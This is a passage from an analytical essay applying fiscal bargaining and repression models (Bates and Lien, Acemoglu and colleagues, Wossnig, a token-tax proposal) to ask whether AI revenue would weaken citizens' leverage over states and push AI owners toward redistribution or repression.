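The concession is worth 12.5 however much outside revenue there is, so a ruler who always wants more money would make it whenever the policy itself cost the ruler less than that. Bates and Lien derive their results "given a need for revenues", and the AI argument depends on what this need is like. Outside revenue weakens the bargain only if the need has a limit, or if extra money is worth less to a ruler who already has plenty. For example, a ruler who concedes only for at least a 10% increase in revenue would stop conceding once outside revenue passed 62.5. Khan (2014), in *From Revenues to Democracy?*, developed a formal model in which higher tax revenue or lower resource rents enhance democracy, so a model can produce the effect,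 but the effect is not automatic.

The idea that a state's needs are limited also fits badly with the competition between states that both AI works predict, because a competing state would have a use for every additional euro. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competition to push governments into adopting AI, and Drago and Laine warn that a country that used AI taxes to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

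A shrinking tax base has the opposite effect of a windfall. If the landowners' assets fall in value from 100 to 80, they pay 40 instead of 50. A ruler who needs 60 could previously ignore the merchants, but now has to concede to them because ignoring them would raise only 52.5. If 10 of outside revenue also arrives, it replaces what the landowners no longer pay. AI would therefore make the ruler more independent only if it brought in more revenue than it took away.

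But AI could also weaken the bargain by leaving people with less to offer. If the merchants lose nine tenths of their wealth, the concession raises only 1.25, and even a very greedy ruler may not think it worthwhile. This supports the argument for an intelligence curse better than Drago and Laine's own comparison with oil does. They write that people in a rentier state could do things worth taxing, but that the government has no reason to help them do so. People replaced by AI might have nothing left to tax, even if the government badly needed the money.

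## Would AI free the state from taxpayers, or tie it to the owners of AI?

A state funded by taxes on AI companies would still have taxpayers. They would be far fewer than today's workers, and they might find it much easier to move what they own. By the logic of Bates and Lien's 1985 model, the state would have a reason to make concessions to the owners of AI.

The earlier example shows this if we replace the landowners with workers and the merchants with AI firms. Workers cannot hide any income because employers report their wages to the state. The firms move profits out of the state's reach, as the merchants hid goods, and at any given tax rate a concession again halves the share they withhold. Suppose AI then cuts workers' taxable income from 100 to 20 and raises the firms' from 100 to 240.

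| | Revenue from workers | Revenue from firms, no concession | Revenue from firms, with concession | Total, no concession | Total, with concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 62.5 | 75 |
| After AI | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 |

Total taxable income has grown from 200 to 260, but the most the state can collect without a concession has fallen from 62.5 to 40. A state that needs 60 could ignore the firms before but now cannot. A state that needs 70 must give the firms the policy they want, perhaps cheap electricity or light regulation, and also tax them at the maximum rate of 50%. The workers still pay half their income and have no more influence than the landowners had.

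A state that owned the AI would be closer to an oil state. The 240 would go directly to the treasury, and the government would have no private owners to please. The comparison with Saudi Arabia in *The Intelligence Curse* fits this case better than it fits the case Drago and Laine describe, in which governments tax private companies.

### How easily could AI leave?

Some parts of an AI company can move much more easily than others. Its model is a set of files that it can run wherever there are enough chips. Its profits can move even if nothing physical does. For example, a British customer of OpenAI signs a contract with the company's Irish or American arm, so the payment leaves Britain as a fee that ordinary British corporate tax does not reach. Wossnig (2026) gives this example in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, which uses a simulated economy to find out which taxes would reach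 AI profits.

The simulated country resembles Britain and buys its AI from a foreign owner. The owner charges well above cost, and the surplus comes to about 13% of national output. If the country does not tax the surplus, the owner spends it on shares in local businesses and ends up with 69% of the country's capital.

| Tax | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
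| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on the value AI earns in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Moving the computing abroad hardly changes these results. The levy on AI's value raises about 3.7% of output whether all of the computing is done in the country or only a fifth of it. Wossnig accepts that this is because the levy applies to value earned from local customers, not to servers. The owner gains more by changing where it books its profits. With several taxes in force, this cuts revenue from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A state can counter some of this profit shifting with stricter accounting rules, but it cannot do so when an owner physically leaves.

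The simulated owner also has less leverage than the merchants did. When the ruler made no concession, revenue from the merchants peaked at a tax rate of 25%. Revenue from the levy is still rising at 40%, even though the owner supplies less AI and output falls to 78% of its untaxed level. If higher rates keep bringing in more money, a state has less need to offer a concession. But Wossnig capped how far output could fall and assumed the size of the owner's surplus, so the simulation cannot show how much leverage AI owners would have.

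Foreign owners may not need to threaten to leave, because their own government can pressure other governments. The United States has treated taxes on digital services as discrimination against its companies and threatened tariffs in response. Wossnig reports that Canada repealed its tax and India dropped a similar levy. But competition could weaken the owners. If free models became as good as paid ones, the surplus would shrink, and the owners would have less to bargain with, but the state would also have less to tax.

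Data centres are slow to relocate. Wossnig estimates that the building lasts 15 to 30 years, while the most advanced chips are out of date in two or three. The owner cannot move the building but can decide not to refit it as its chips age. Local people have the most leverage before construction begins, and residents in many parts of the United States have opposed new data centres at that stage.

These residents have some control over something AI firms need, and their power depends on local democracy, not on their wages or taxes. But a developer can try the next county, and a higher level of government may be able to override a local decision.

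### Taxing AI where people use it

Customers are the least mobile part of an AI business. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. The tax could be, for example, 10% of the bill. The user's country would collect it wherever the model ran, so countries without AI companies would also receive money.

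A tax of this kind would make the treasury depend less on AI owners. If it raised 30 in the example, the state would reach 70 without any concession, as long as the firms' profits did not fall. But customers could avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem and suggest that governments keep a register of advanced chips. They also worry that the United States or China could block the tax, and think that countries acting together would be harder to stop than one country alone.

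They would exempt businesses that use AI to make other things, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption is a serious weakness if the aim is to replace lost taxes on wages, because a company that replaces its staff with AI would be exempt. Wossnig objects to taxing tokens because providers decide how to divide text into them. Taxing a percentage of the bill would partly avoid this problem, but the revenue would fall whenever AI became cheaper.

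### Why did workers get the vote?

Bates and Lien's model can explain why a king listened to merchants, but it cannot by itself explain why the vote spread to nearly all adults. Most workers own little and cannot leave a country as easily as capital can, so they would never have gained the vote if mobility alone decided who was represented.

One explanation is that rulers needed soldiers. According to the research von Knebel reviews, leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they also extended political rights, and most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around the time of major wars. Another explanation is that industry needed educated workers, so the rich had more reason to support schools and other policies that helped the poor. But von Knebel points out that the benefits of schooling take decades to appear, and any one factory owner would have received only a small part of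 them.

A third explanation is fear of revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, is believed to have said its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that such fear was the main cause, partly because countries with more heavily armed citizens are not generally more democratic. This evidence is weak, because crowds and strikers can threaten a government without guns, as East Germans did in 1989. The review also concentrates on transitions that rulers began or helped, and leaves out revolutions.

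AI would affect these sources of power differently. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the need for soldiers, but not to replace them all soon, and thinks citizens might keep some protection as long as their taxes pay for wars. Autonomous weapons could also spread to rebels. Governments would then still have reason to fear a revolt, as would everyone else.

Like Garfinkel, von Knebel argues that mobile capital made democracy safer for the rich. AI wealth stuck in one place, as oil is, would give its owners more reason to oppose democracy. In Bates and Lien's model, the danger comes from AI wealth that can move, because its owners win concessions that other people do not. Ordinary people could therefore lose influence whether or not AI wealth is mobile.

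### Would the owners of AI share or repress?

In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu and colleagues model the choice between sharing wealth and using force. Each worker decides whether to join a revolt. If she stays at work, she earns a wage *w*. If she revolts, she bears a loss *c*, and she receives a reward *b* only if the revolt succeeds. It succeeds if enough others join, but each worker has only imperfect information about how many are needed. In the solution, the regime survives with probability (*w* + *c*) / *b*.

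Successful rebels would seize the income from capital, and their reward equals *β* times capital income per worker, so a higher *β* means a stronger threat of revolt. If *c* is zero, the regime's probability of survival is labour income divided by *β* times capital income. For example, if *β* is 2, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving when workers receive 60% of national income, but a 33% chance when they receive 40%.

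Individual companies ignore this danger when they automate. A state that acts for all owners of capital does not, and it can respond in two ways:

- **Redistribution.** The state taxes income to pay for public services, which workers lose if they revolt. As wages disappear, services have to do more to keep workers from revolting. If workers value services at three times what they cost, the best tax rate for the owners rises from 37.5% when the labour share is 60% to 50% when it is zero.
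- **Repression.** The state pays for security forces, at a cost that is a fixed share of output however much of the work machines do.

The values in one of Acemoglu and colleagues' illustrations show how owners choose between repression and redistribution in a fully automated economy with an output of 100. Repression uses up 60 and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt, so the owners can expect 95% of the remaining 40, or 38. Redistribution lets them keep 50, but with *β* at 2.5 the regime has only a 60% chance of surviving, so they can expect 30 and choose repression instead. If *β* were 1.6, the regime would have a 94% chance of surviving under redistribution. The owners could then expect 47, so they would redistribute.

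The main result is that automation makes repression more attractive to the state. As capital accumulates, the state either represses from the start or redistributes for a time and then represses, unless a revolt succeeds first. It may redistribute at first if it has little capital. The result holds even if companies can create new kinds of work for people, but it fails if the threat of revolt is weak enough for public services to contain it cheaply, if repression is too expensive or ineffective, or if workers value public services very highly.

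Acemoglu and colleagues then consider a democracy in which workers tax capital at the highest rate they can. With the same values, the owners of a very large capital stock would support a coup if this rate were above 62%. If repression cost only 20% of output, that threshold would fall to 24%. AI surveillance could lower the cost of repression, and so make owners willing to support a coup at lower tax rates. Capital mobility helps democracy here, because voters can't tax owners as heavily if they can hide capital abroad, so owners have less to gain from a coup.

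This is a theory of incentives, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that it still needs evidence. In the model, the owners can organise a coup together, and no soldier or official refuses to help them. For most of the paper, the owners already control the state, so the paper is a better guide to what an autocracy might do with AI than to whether a democracy would become an autocracy.

### Would established democracies keep control?

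Citizens who already have votes and courts can use them to claim a share of AI revenue, even if the state no longer needs their taxes. Norway is the main example. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly high levels of democracy did not.

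Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well run as Norway and that it is hard for others to catch up quickly. This matters less for the United States or the European Union, which already have elections and independent courts, than for countries that would have to build them. But existing institutions can also fail. Von Knebel cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start to become autocratic.

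Norway is also an imperfect test, because its government never stopped needing its people. Most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and it needed people to run its oil industry, army and civil service. Drago and Laine argue that AI could replace people in all of these roles. They add that AI will not run out, whereas countries such as Saudi Arabia have a reason to develop other industries because they must prepare for life after oil. If they are right, we can learn little from Norway's success about a state that could do without its people altogether.

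They do not expect the threat of revolt to protect people either. A government that shares its wealth out of fear, as Oman's did, still has no economic reason to share it and could return to repression later. With AI, such a government could detect nearly all serious threats early and use cheap drones against an uprising.

### What would a public fund change?

Suppose the state in the example owned a quarter of the AI firms and they paid out all their profits. It would receive 60 in dividends and 10 from workers, which is the 70 it needs. It would no longer have to make concessions to the firms' other owners, but it would not depend on its citizens either. A public fund can therefore protect a government from AI companies without giving ordinary people any new power over the government. The benefits people got from the fund would depend on the power they already had, which in Norway was considerable.

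Whether the government saves the money or hands it out also matters. In Wossnig's simulation, saving the revenue from the 10% levy raises the government's net worth from 0.9 to 2.8 times annual output. Giving residents the revenue from the 30% tax on fees leaves net worth at 0.9 but produces the lowest wealth inequality. Wossnig favours saving most of the money because this gives the public a stake in the automated economy. The bargain is a reason for caution, because a government with a large fund needs less from everyone.

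Regular payments to citizens would leave the government in control of less money, but people who lived on them would depend on a government that could stop paying. Citizens would be in a stronger position if they owned the AI shares themselves and the government had to tax the dividends for revenue. If they could also sell the shares or move them abroad, they would have the same kind of leverage as Bates and Lien's merchants.
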